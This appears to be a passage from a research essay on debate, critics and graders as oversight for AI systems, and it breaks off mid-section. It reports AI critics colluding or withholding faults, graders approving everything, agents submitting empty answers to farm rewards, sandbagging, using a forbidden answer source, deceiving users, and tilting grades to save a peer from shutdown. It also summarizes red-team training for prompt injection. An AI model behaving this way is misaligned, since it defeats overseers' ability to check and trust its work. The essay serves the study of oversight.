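The researcher Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent this kind of cooperation, even among AI systems far more capable than people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he lists conditions that make collusion harder: many systems with different histories and opposed goals, little communication, one-off decisions, and a plan that fails if any system defects. He adds that these conditions are often useful anyway, because a developer who wants good answers has reason to use several different systems to propose answers and several others to find flaws in them.

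Extra critics help only if they behave differently from one another. Suppose each critic has a 50% chance of hiding a certain fault. The chance that all five critics hide it is about 3% if they decide independently, but still 50% if they are copies that always make the same choice.

By Drexler's criteria, a debate between two copies is a mixed case. There are only two agents, and they are as similar as possible. But one honest critique is enough to expose a fault, each debate can be a separate episode, and the agents may have little chance to communicate. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the critic sees the author's finished solution but not its private reasoning.

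Irving and colleagues suggest relaxing that last restriction by letting each agent see the other's earlier internal activity. They expect this to make it easy for each agent to discover the other's intentional lies. This access would also give two cooperating agents a channel that the judge can't easily read.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejects Drexler's conclusion. He thinks it is hubris to expect an arrangement designed by people to stop 20 systems much smarter than people from cooperating if they could all do better that way. They could predict one another's reasoning and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. He allows that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might betray each other, but thinks current training methods give far too little control over a model's goals to arrange this.

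Drexler replies that some groups of AI systems may well collude, but that this doesn't show that every possible group would. He is particularly cautious about copies, and says that for some purposes a designer should count several copies as a single source of information. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, and asks what they could do to protect people from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answers that they could help design and test defences while people still have the advantage.

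Yudkowsky's point about opposite goals shows the main gap in the zero-sum argument. Debate makes the two models' scores exact opposites, but the argument also relies on the assumption that their goals will be opposite. Drexler's conditions could still help when that assumption fails, since a critic with a different history is less likely to share the author's goal. But neither Yudkowsky nor Drexler offers an experiment, and they disagree about systems much more capable than those in the experiments described below.

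### What would a developer have to prove?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a safety case would need for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer would have to show that training had taught the AI to debate well, that good debating requires mostly honest answers, that the AI would stay honest once people were using it, and that a few remaining errors couldn't cause a disaster.

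If the debaters leave some arguments untried during training, which is a form of exploration hacking, training may not have taught them to debate well. Buhl and colleagues therefore require evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards this way. A critic that hides a fault could score higher by mentioning it, so this evidence would also count against collusion. This makes the developer's job easier, because they only have to look for rewards the model could have earned and didn't, rather than define or detect a secret agreement.

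They suggest several ways to look for such rewards. A developer could have a weaker model that it trusts write many critiques and see how well the best one does. If the best of 100 wins 60% of the votes, and the stronger model's critiques usually win 40%, the stronger model may be holding back. They also suggest training the critic further against an unchanging author to see whether the author's score falls. That may reveal ordinary gaps in training, but a critic deliberately holding back could keep doing so. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

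The judge might also collude. People can't judge millions of debates, so developers would train a model to imitate human verdicts. Buhl and colleagues worry that this model might deliberately misreport what people would decide, "perhaps in collusion with the system we are training". The zero-sum rule doesn't prevent this, because the judge isn't one of the players. If the judge always favours the author, the two scores still add to 1, but the critic gains nothing by finding faults.

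As evidence, they propose tests showing that the judge isn't capable of this kind of scheming. That seems plausible for a judge much weaker than the debaters, but they leave open whether it would work for more capable judges. They also hope the measures used against scheming debaters would work on the judge.

Copies might also cooperate across separate runs. In the sketch, the developer resets the research system regularly so that it can't carry out a long plan. Suppose each run involves 10,000 actions, of which 0.1% are harmful, and serious sabotage takes 50 harmful actions. One run includes only about ten, but ten runs pursuing the same plan would include 100. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies might manage this without exchanging messages, since they are the same underlying system and could each arrive at the same plan by reasoning.

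They conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. Even if it were strong, it would cover only settings where the system has to do many harmful things to cause a catastrophe.

### A critic that needed no reward

Experiments so far give more evidence about whether a critic is useful than about whether two copies would collude. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested debate without training any model. It used *best-of-n* selection, producing many outputs and keeping the one with the best score. This imitates some of the pressure of training because it favours whatever the judge rewards.

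For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading a critique, a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged how likely the solution was to be correct. The researchers could then select solutions that received high scores, critiques that led to low scores, or both. The main tests covered 28 questions in programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles.

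Without a critic, selecting the programming solutions that the judge liked best raised the author's win rate but lowered the share of solutions that were correct. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy, and it had a similar effect on the proofs.

For example, the judge might give a correct solution 0.7 and a more persuasive wrong one 0.8, so the wrong one is selected because it scores higher. If critiques lower the scores to 0.65 and 0.4 respectively, the correct one is selected instead.

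Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy compared with using ordinary ones. On these tasks, then, the benefit came from having a critic and not from setting its reward against the author's. Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, so one copy exposed faults in another copy's work when it was only told to criticise.

That is reassuring about present models, but it is a weak test of the zero-sum argument. Best-of-n selection can only choose among outputs a model already produces, so it can't show whether long training would teach two copies to cooperate. It also couldn't correct a critic that never mentioned a certain fault. Arcadia adds that the questions may have been too easy for a better critic to matter, and that noise would hide small benefits.

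The critics also raised false alarms. The researchers turned off the model's private reasoning to save money, so the critic often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to doubt the critic. Letting the author answer the critic raised accuracy on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

### A debate that barely trained

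In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did train their models. They used a form of debate designed to stop a debater from hiding a flaw in a complicated argument. A *prover* breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* judges how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses one for further debate, ideally one the estimator has misjudged. When the claims are simple enough, a stronger AI model checks them.

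Both players started as copies of the same small language model with 1 billion weights, and training updated each copy separately. They debated claims about long reading passages. The estimator lost points equal to the square of its error, so if it estimated 80%, it lost 0.04 points if the claim was true and 0.64 if it was false. If it estimated 50%, it lost 0.25 either way.

The debates were often uninformative. In a sample debate from a larger version with 3 billion weights, the estimator gave answers near 50% at every level, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou say the players settled into degenerate strategies, and conclude that good incentives in theory don't necessarily produce good behaviour in training.

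The two players made vague statements and avoided testing each other most likely because the 1-billion-weight prover never learned to play, although this behavior might look like collusion. The prover hardly changed during training, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. It was updated only once every five rounds, so a run of 100 rounds gave it at most 20 updates. Versions with 3 and 8 billion weights did little better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

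This is evidence that debate can fail for reasons unrelated to collusion. It is almost no evidence about whether capable debaters would cooperate, because a model has to learn how to debate before it can learn to collude.

### Letting the critic agree

Some researchers prefer to make the agents partners. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains one model to talk to users and another to give it feedback on safety, with a reward that both can earn by working together. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that making debaters opponents can be worse for learning than having them cooperate, and finds that small errors in the judge's feedback can cause disproportionately large losses in accuracy. The second result is a reason for caution about partners too, because agents that share a reward gain nothing by exposing each other when the judge is wrong.

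Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a compromise in which the critic chooses whether to agree with the author, and both can win or lose. They compared it with having the author defend its answer alone. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, where it made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer.

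It didn't help in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed in one of these pairings, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. A weak judge may check answers less carefully because a critic is present, which would make a lenient critic more dangerous.

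Those experiments didn't train the models on the results of their debates. For training, the researchers have proposed a *mixed-sum* game, in which the two scores don't always add up to zero. When author and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong, and neither gains or loses if they are right. The table uses an assumed stake of one point each time.

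| Author's answer | Critic | Author's score | Critic's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Disagrees | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Disagrees | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Agrees | −1 | −1 | −2 |

This fixes two weaknesses of the zero-sum rule. A critic no longer scores higher by inventing a fault in a correct answer than by agreeing with it. A model trained on the sum of both scores now has an incentive to flag its own mistakes, because it loses 2 points if it stays quiet. But the sum still gives it no incentive to answer correctly, since a correct answer and a wrong answer that the critic exposes both total zero. Scoring the roles separately solves that, because the author then loses a point for every wrong answer.

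But the joint penalty works only if the developer knows the right answer. When the two agents agree on a wrong answer, the judge hears no objection, and the developer can't penalise a mistake that nobody has pointed out. In earlier experiments with coding and reasoning tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong, and that reading the debate made this worse. If such a judge decided when to apply the penalty, two agents that agreed on a plausible wrong answer would usually escape it.

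A developer can run a program to see whether it works, or compare a puzzle's solution with the answer key. A research plan or a policy recommendation may have no answer key, and people need debate most for these tasks.

A partial solution is to mix in some questions with known answers, much as engineers in Gujarat rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Suppose two colluding agents together gain 1 point whenever a wrong answer passes, and the developer knows the answers to 5% of the questions. Colluding then lowers their expected score if their combined penalty for being caught is more than 19 points. This assumes that the agents can't tell which questions have known answers. If those are all programming puzzles and the rest are research plans, the agents could be honest about the puzzles and still collude on the plans.

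## What happens when one model is trained as both author and critic?

Scoring the two roles separately should, in theory, stop a shared network from earning points by flagging its own faults. But researchers who train one network in both roles warn that the author may start writing answers that are easy to reject, or the critic may approve almost everything. Both outcomes resemble the collusion described in earlier sections, though they can arise without anyone planning them.

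### Empty answers

The "Empty Solution Loop" that Singh and colleagues describe is the closest AI case of self-flagging. Their model writes computer programs and also scores them, and a set of tests shows which programs work. As author, the model earns 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. As verifier, it scores two programs at a time and earns more the closer its scores are to the test results. An empty program is very easy to mark as wrong, so the model could submit one instead of a real attempt, then collect the verifier's reward for rejecting it.

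The verifier's reward doesn't come out of the author's, so this is a case of outside funding, like the engineer who plants a flaw for a friend to report. The author gives up only the chance that an honest attempt would have worked. Say an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, the verifier judges honest attempts with accuracy a, and the verifier's reward has a weight of λ. If training credits the model with both rewards together, an honest attempt is worth p + λa on average and an empty answer is worth λ. The empty answer does better when

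p < λ(1 − a).

With λ at 1, the value Singh and colleagues used, and a verifier that is 80% accurate, the threshold is 20%. On a problem the model solves 10% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.9 and an empty answer earns 1. On a problem it solves half the time, an honest attempt earns 1.3 and is clearly better. The incentive to give an empty answer is therefore strongest when the problem is hard and the verifier is unreliable. Raising the verifier's accuracy to 95% would lower the threshold to 5%.

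It isn't obvious how training would lead to this, though, because Singh and colleagues reward the two roles separately instead of crediting the model with the sum of their rewards. They use test results to compare each program only with other programs for the same problem. The verifier's reward reinforces only the text of its verdicts, so it doesn't offset the 0 that an empty program scores.

A less direct route seems more plausible. For each problem, the model writes four programs. If all four fail, none is better than average, so the author learns nothing from that problem. At a 10% success rate, all four fail about 66% of the time. Meanwhile, the verifier's training keeps changing the same weights, which may also change the author's behaviour. If those changes pushed the author towards empty answers on hard problems, its own training would do little to correct this. Singh and colleagues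 also left out the term that usually pulls a model back towards its starting behaviour.

They report a case in which the verifier's reward harmed the author. A verifier can avoid being badly wrong by giving every program a middling score. To prevent this, they reward it only for scores within 0.2 of the true score, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a version of the system that scores one program at a time, leaving out this threshold made the *author's* programs much worse. But they give no figures for the Empty Solution Loop itself and describe it as something that may happen, so it is best treated as a plausible failure that they designed against.

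Their remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs that include at least one correct program, so that it gets no reward from a pair of empty programs. This is simple and probably effective, but it relies on tests that show which programs are correct. The verifier is also never trained on two wrong programs, although an important part of checking is recognising when every available answer is wrong. At a 10% success rate, about two-thirds of problems would provide no training for the verifier.

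With these safeguards, sharing weights helped. The shared model spent half of its training attempts on verifying, yet its first-try success rate was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs. Training lasted 150 steps, and the researchers kept the version that did best on separate problems, so these results wouldn't show any later collapse.

### A grader that approves everything

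The verifier in that experiment earned its reward by being accurate. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a model grades itself without being rewarded for accuracy. The model learned to follow detailed instructions, such as to write exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". Another model turned each request into a checklist. The model in training then judged its own response item by item, and its reward was the fraction of items it approved.

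At the start, the model followed 73.9% of the instructions in IFEval, a benchmark that a program can score. By step 400 it followed only 55.1%, while the grades it gave itself improved. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse".

Suppose a response satisfies six of ten items. The model can raise its reward from 0.6 to 0.7 by learning to satisfy another item, or to 1 by learning to approve everything. Both changes are made to the same weights, and the training signal doesn't favor better writing over easier grading. Shared blind spots add to the problem, because the critic is likely to overrate the responses that the author produces most easily.

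An overseen party that controls its only challenger is in a similar position. It is penalized for each fault it reports and gets no reward for reporting it, so r is effectively zero. No bribe is necessary, because the grader's approval is the author's reward.

Dash and colleagues tried several ways to stabilise the training. They had the model vote several times on each item, which reduces the effect of a single poor judgement. They also trained the grader on examples with known labels, and on the model's own recent responses that had either at least 75% approval, which counted as a pass, or at most 37.5%, which counted as a failure. They also penalised votes to approve an item when its response hadn't passed every item.

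With labelled examples, three votes per item and a fairly strong penalty, the model reached 74.8% after 100 steps. Weakening the penalty raised this to 75.6%, perhaps because a strong penalty also discourages the grader from approving good work. Adding the recent responses raised it to 76.3%, and increasing the votes to eight per item raised it to 77.0%.

The table compares these results with those for separate graders. The runs had different lengths, so small differences don't mean much.

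| Who graded the responses | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without stabilisers | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, with stabilisers | 100 | 74.8–77.0% |
| A frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| A separate model with 20 billion weights | 500 | 84.2% |
| A separate model with 120 billion weights | 500 | 85.0% |
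| A program that checks the rules exactly | 500 | 88.9% |

The most informative comparison is the frozen copy, which had the same blind spots as the author but couldn't become more lenient through training. With this grader, the author neither collapsed nor improved. Freezing the grader therefore seems to remove the incentive to inflate grades, but the author learns little from a grader no better than itself.

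The stabilised runs stopped after 100 steps, long before the step at which the unstabilised model reached 55.1%. They show that the model can improve for a while, but we can't tell whether it would still be improving at step 400. The labels for recent responses are a possible weakness because they come from the grader's own votes. If six of eight votes wrongly approve an item, it enters the training data labelled as correct.

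### Why harsher penalties weaken auditing

Rewarding the grader for accuracy doesn't settle how large the reward should be. In the solver and auditor game of Agarwal and colleagues, each side's best choice depends on the other's rewards. With the hypothetical rewards used earlier, the auditor gains by checking as long as fewer than 75% of answers are good. Suppose a bad answer earns the solver 2 extra points and getting caught takes away 10. The solver then gains from bad answers only if the auditor checks fewer than 20% of them.

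The two sides balance when 75% of answers are good and the auditor inspects 20%. If the solver's penalty doubles to 20, the auditor needs to inspect only 10% of answers to deter the solver, but the share of good answers stays at 75% because it depends on the auditor's rewards. Uninspected bad answers rise from 20% to 22.5% of the total. To get more good answers, the designer has to reward the auditor more for each bad answer it catches. Raising that reward from 10 points to 100 would raise the share of good answers to about 97%. Rollups work the same way, since a proposer's rate of cheating depends on what the challenger can earn.

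Agarwal and colleagues point out that training generally won't settle at this balance. When the auditor checks more closely, the solver becomes more careful, so the auditor checks less closely and the cycle can begin again. They therefore keep changing the rewards. A controller chooses one of eight reward tables, trains both models under it for a while, measures the results on fresh problems, and gradually favours the tables that work best.

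The experiment used programming problems. The solver either wrote a program or declined, and the auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined. Both started as the same kind of 7-billion-weight model, but each had its own *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that can be trained while the rest stay fixed. Training one role therefore didn't alter the other.

Wrong programs, which Agarwal and colleagues count as hallucinations, fell from 62% of all responses to 29%. The best method with fixed rewards ended at 60%, so changing the rewards reduced hallucinations by a relative 52%. On a separate benchmark, the solver produced wrong programs for 57% of problems, compared with 84% under a simple fixed reward, a relative reduction of 32%.

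Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On the separate benchmark, it was right more often when it tried, but it solved fewer problems overall than the solver with the simple reward. By the researchers' own measure of value, it also did worse than the untrained model. They ran each method only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

That measure of value could encourage planted faults, because it assigns 0.5 to a bug the auditor catches and only 0.1 to an honest refusal. When the solver can't solve a problem, deliberately writing a broken program that the auditor then catches would therefore score higher than declining, and the controller might select rewards that encourage this. There is no sign that it did, given how often the solver declined. Raising the reward for refusals is also risky. When a solver was trained alone and rewarded for declining, it declined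 almost everything.

Agarwal and colleagues give possible collusion as one reason for setting both models' rewards together. But their main results measure wrong programs and missed bugs, so they wouldn't show whether an auditor that failed to report a bug was covering for the solver or couldn't find the bug.

### Attackers that train their own targets

In automated red-teaming, the challenger is an attacker model that tries to make a defender model misbehave. A colluding attacker would send weak attacks, so that the defender appeared safe without having learned much.

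Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single network as both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it to mislead the defender. A separate model judges the request and the defender's reply. The attacker wins points if the defender helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless, and the defender loses the same number.

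Half of the requests are harmless because a defender given only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a small reward, outside the zero-sum part of the game, for preserving the intent of the original request. Without that reward, it could let the defender win by turning a dangerous request into a harmless one.

Liu and colleagues compare each role's scores only with other scores for the same role. They found this critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards. This fits the previous section's point that the two roles' updates can cancel when added together.

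The defenders became safer. For a model with 14 billion weights, the success rate of one set of disguised harmful requests fell from 74% to 37%. Success rates also fell by about 31% on average for three automated attack methods that the defenders hadn't trained against, but one of those methods still succeeded at least 62% of the time against every model tested.

Training both roles also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%.

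OpenAI used separate models for a much larger project. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to find *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practised against many defenders. In early experiments with only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With nine defenders, an attack that beat one didn't always beat the others, so the attacker had to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

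An attack earns no reward if it breaks the rules, for instance by altering material that a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender has to finish its original task as well as resist the attack, so it can't win by doing nothing. The two sides' rewards usually aren't exact opposites.

Wallace and colleagues then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6. In a simulation based on a 2025 public red-teaming challenge, less than 4% of the attacker's attempts succeeded against the new model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from that challenge except one, which the researchers attributed to a grading error. On harder attacks and scenarios kept out of training, its resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

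Neither project set out to test for collusion, but their results provide some indirect evidence about it. If the attacker had regularly let the defender win, the defender would have been weak against other attackers. Both projects' defenders improved against attacks from other sources, so widespread leniency seems unlikely. An attacker that ignored one narrow weakness would be much harder to notice, especially if the outside testers didn't know about that weakness either.

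Using many defenders helps against narrow attacks, but it doesn't make the attacker independent. GPT-Red and the models it practised on came from the same company, and some of those models may share its blind spots. Attacks from outside the company are therefore a useful check, even when the attacker and defender have separate weights.

### Reviewers who learn not to check

Reviewers can also become lenient without any change to their weights. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two copies of one model that work together for ten rounds. In each round, each agent solves its own task and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only if it has received the complete log of that work, but the logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and an agent can send only about 1,000. An agent that follows the rules must therefore always reject.

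After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts were right. The work is correct about 87% of the time, so an agent that follows the rules and rejects work without the log usually learns that its verdict was wrong. If a correct verdict scores 10 points, accepting without the log scores 8.7 on average and rejecting scores 1.3. In general, accepting unchecked work scores higher than rejecting it whenever the other agent is right more than half the time.

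The agents write private notes after each round, and they gradually weaken the rule in these notes. One agent that had just been told it was wrong to reject wrote that it should interpret the rule as asking for "sufficient evidence", and it accepted the other agent's work in the next round. No agent accepted work without the log in the first round, but over all ten rounds both agents did so 65% of the time.

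Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but it is looser than the collusion in earlier sections. The agents don't pay each other and needn't agree on anything. Accepting work that is right 87% of the time is a reasonable guess, but nobody catches the other 13%. This behavior is closer to the verifier's dilemma, in which good work gives people little reason to check.

One remedy is a larger penalty for accepting bad work, but it would have to grow as the agents improve. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and accepting bad work carries an additional penalty. If 87% of the work is correct, the additional penalty has to exceed about 11 points to make rejection worthwhile. That threshold rises to 36 points at 95% and 196 at 99%. A designer would therefore need to know how good the agents are to set the penalty.

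Luo and colleagues instead reward verdicts according to the evidence behind them. Without the complete log, an agent scores 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work is correct. With the log, it scores 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. An agent that never receives the log can therefore avoid penalties by rejecting everything, but it earns no points. A simple program compares the messages with the original text to check whether the complete log arrived.

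The shared model was trained on 192 six-round games. In new ten-round games, the rate at which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. The trained agents were still told that most of their rejections were wrong, but they rarely relaxed the rule in response. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log 8.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an untrained reviewer.

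Because the author and reviewer share weights, training that improves only the reviewer can evidently weaken the author's skills. In one version, the researchers trained the agents' reviewing and messages but not their work on their own tasks. After four rounds of updates, the agents solved 81% of their tasks, down from 86% before training. When the researchers also rewarded correct work, the agents solved 87%, and the collusion rate in six-round games fell from 25% to 8%.

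More capable models weren't necessarily more careful. Of the ten untrained models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, but both agents accepted without the log in 82% of its rounds. The lowest rate was 14%, for Gemma 4 31B. The comparison favours the trained model, which had practised this game, but it suggests that using a better model won't solve the problem of a reward that discourages checking.

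### Choosing a remedy

Outside ground truth is the most dependable remedy when it exists. Singh and colleagues use tests to identify which pairs contain a correct program, and Dash and colleagues got their best result with exact rules. When work has no answer key, developers can at least mix in some questions with known answers, as suggested in the last section.

Separate weights prevent the author's training from changing the critic, but the author can still learn to fool an unchanging critic. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* by training a separate monitor alongside the agent. In one of their tests, an agent answers questions by searching for information but also has access to a forbidden source of correct answers. Ordinary training for success led agents to use that source almost every time.

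The monitor needed training too in experiments with an agent of 8 billion weights. With an untrained monitor, the agent used the forbidden source in 25% of tasks and answered 38% correctly without it. With a trained monitor, it stopped using the source and answered 47% correctly. A trained monitor with only 3 billion weights worked about as well, so the critic doesn't have to be as capable as the author.

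Li and colleagues also tried an agent that monitored itself. It avoided the forbidden source but answered only 27% of the questions correctly. In a separate role-playing test, it deceived users 74% of the time, compared with 7% for the agent with a trained monitor. The monitor also had to support its accusations with evidence, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of separate weights.

For each accusation, the monitor names the suspicious behaviour, quotes the record and explains the connection. A program first confirms that the quotations are real, and a fixed model then decides whether they support the accusation. When Li and colleagues removed the check on quotations, the fixed model approved about half of the accusations it should have rejected, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source almost every time.

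Rewarding a critic for evidence makes it harder for the critic to gain from false accusations, and Luo and colleagues show that it can also discourage approval without checking. It is less useful when the critic reads everything but keeps quiet about a fault. There is then no quotation to verify, so someone else has to notice the fault before training can penalise the silence. The critic may also keep quiet about a similar model's faults even when its own reward favours reporting them.

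A developer who has to use one network for both roles could combine these remedies with little extra work by scoring each role separately, including some tasks with known answers, and requiring evidence for accusations. The developer could also keep a frozen copy of the original critic and use it to regrade a sample of answers. If the current critic approves 90% of them and the frozen copy approves 60%, the current critic has either learned to recognise good work that the copy misses or become more lenient. A person could find out which by reviewing the answers on which the two critics disagree.

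## Do AI critics go easy on similar models without being paid to?

Suppose an author model writes a program that crashes when it receives an empty list, and a critic from the same model family approves it despite earning nothing by doing so. The critic may have a *blind spot*, because it didn't think of empty lists either. It may have a *taste* for programs like this one, and rated it highly because it resembles code the critic would write. Or it may have found the crash and not reported it, which is *withholding*. These problems have different remedies, but the approval alone doesn't show which one occurred.

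A developer can try to tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | Swap in an equally wrong answer from an unrelated model | The critic misses that fault too |
| Taste | Reword the answer but keep the fault | The critic now catches it |
| Withholding | Keep the answer but change whose it is or what a bad verdict leads to | The verdict changes |

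These tests aren't conclusive, because a critic that can spot a certain fault but never reports it in any setting will look as if it has a blind spot. Having the critic write the program itself may help. If its own programs always handle empty lists, a blind spot probably isn't why it fails to report that fault in other programs.

### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

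Suppose a critic would get 40% of the author's failed questions wrong itself, and approves any answer that matches its own. If wrong answers were random, it would approve about 13% of the author's errors. At 60% agreement, it approves 24%. (Some of the agreement may be harmless, because good models will share an "error" when the answer key is wrong.)

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity beyond what accuracy alone would produce. They started from an existing formula:

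(observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap).

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

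Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. The correlations between similarity and score were then 0.35 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect.

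Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favour applicants with skills like their own. But the same result could occur without favouritism, because a judge with no answer key has to rely on its own answer, so it will tend to approve the wrong answers it would have given itself.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models could recognise their own outputs and favoured them. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own work. This raised the worry that a critic might recognise the work of a copy of itself and side with that copy.

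Much of this apparent self-preference seems to be poor judgement on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on questions they had answered badly. Each judge chose between its own answer and a better one, then between that better answer and a bad one from another model. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answer 65% of the time and another model's about 42%, so 23 percentage points of the bias depended on whose answer it was. On mathematics problems, it favoured its own wrong answers 21% of the time and other models' 25%.

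Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured remained after this correction. Roytburg and colleagues found consistent results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

Clear criteria don't remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models predict whether programs would pass specific tests. When programs failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own programs as for an unrelated model's. GPT-5 was an extreme case, since the ratio was about 2 or less for ten of the twelve judges. It was also right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so it rarely made this error with other models' programs. The ratio can't show that GPT-5 *preferred* its own code, since GPT-5 may have overlooked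 the same case when writing the program and when checking it.

Taste does seem to matter for open-ended writing. Rewriting both answers in the same style reduced self-preference by a third to a half in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), according to the survey of this research in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026).

But models may share much of that taste. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by AI. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77–95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Across products, research papers and films, models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points more than expected from their general tastes, which could be due to chance. The experiment could easily have missed an effect below about 3 points, and it used models from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company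 that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the question. Other studies in the survey found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points.

### When the critic can see the fault

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared models' ratings of the same text in two conditions. In one, a user presented code or a proposed action in a new conversation. In the other, the same text appeared as something the model had already written or done. Models often rated it as safer or more correct in the second condition. In a simulation where an AI assistant leaked confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the conversation showed the leak as its own action.

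Neither taste nor a blind spot can explain this, because the text was identical and the model identified the danger in the new conversation. The model may not be withholding criticism deliberately, either. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code typically changed its ratings by less than half a point out of 10, and we would expect a larger change if it were protecting its own work on purpose.

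The bias was strongest when a model had actually produced the work, and in the coding tests it often disappeared when another model had. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it ranked a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time, compared with 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers who test a monitor only on other models' work could miss the bias. A simple remedy is to show the critic the work in a new conversation.

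There is also evidence that critics change their grades to protect others. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of earlier work, had critics grade another AI agent that would be shut down if its grade was too low. The critics tilted their grades in the agent's favour, and tilted them more when records showed that the two had worked well together. The quality of the work was the same, so this looks like withholding.

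However, critics were about as lenient towards human employees who would lose their jobs, which counts against the idea that AI models are especially loyal to one another. The replication confirmed the direction of the original effect but not its size, and it relied on another AI model to extract many of the scores. A developer could reduce this kind of leniency by not telling critics what will happen to the author.

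### A habit that outlasted its reward

Critics can also learn to be lenient from a reward and stay lenient after the reward stops. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a game much like the one Luo and colleagues studied. Two agents may accept each other's work only if they have the complete log, which is too long to send. Accepting work without the log breaks the rule but usually earns more points.

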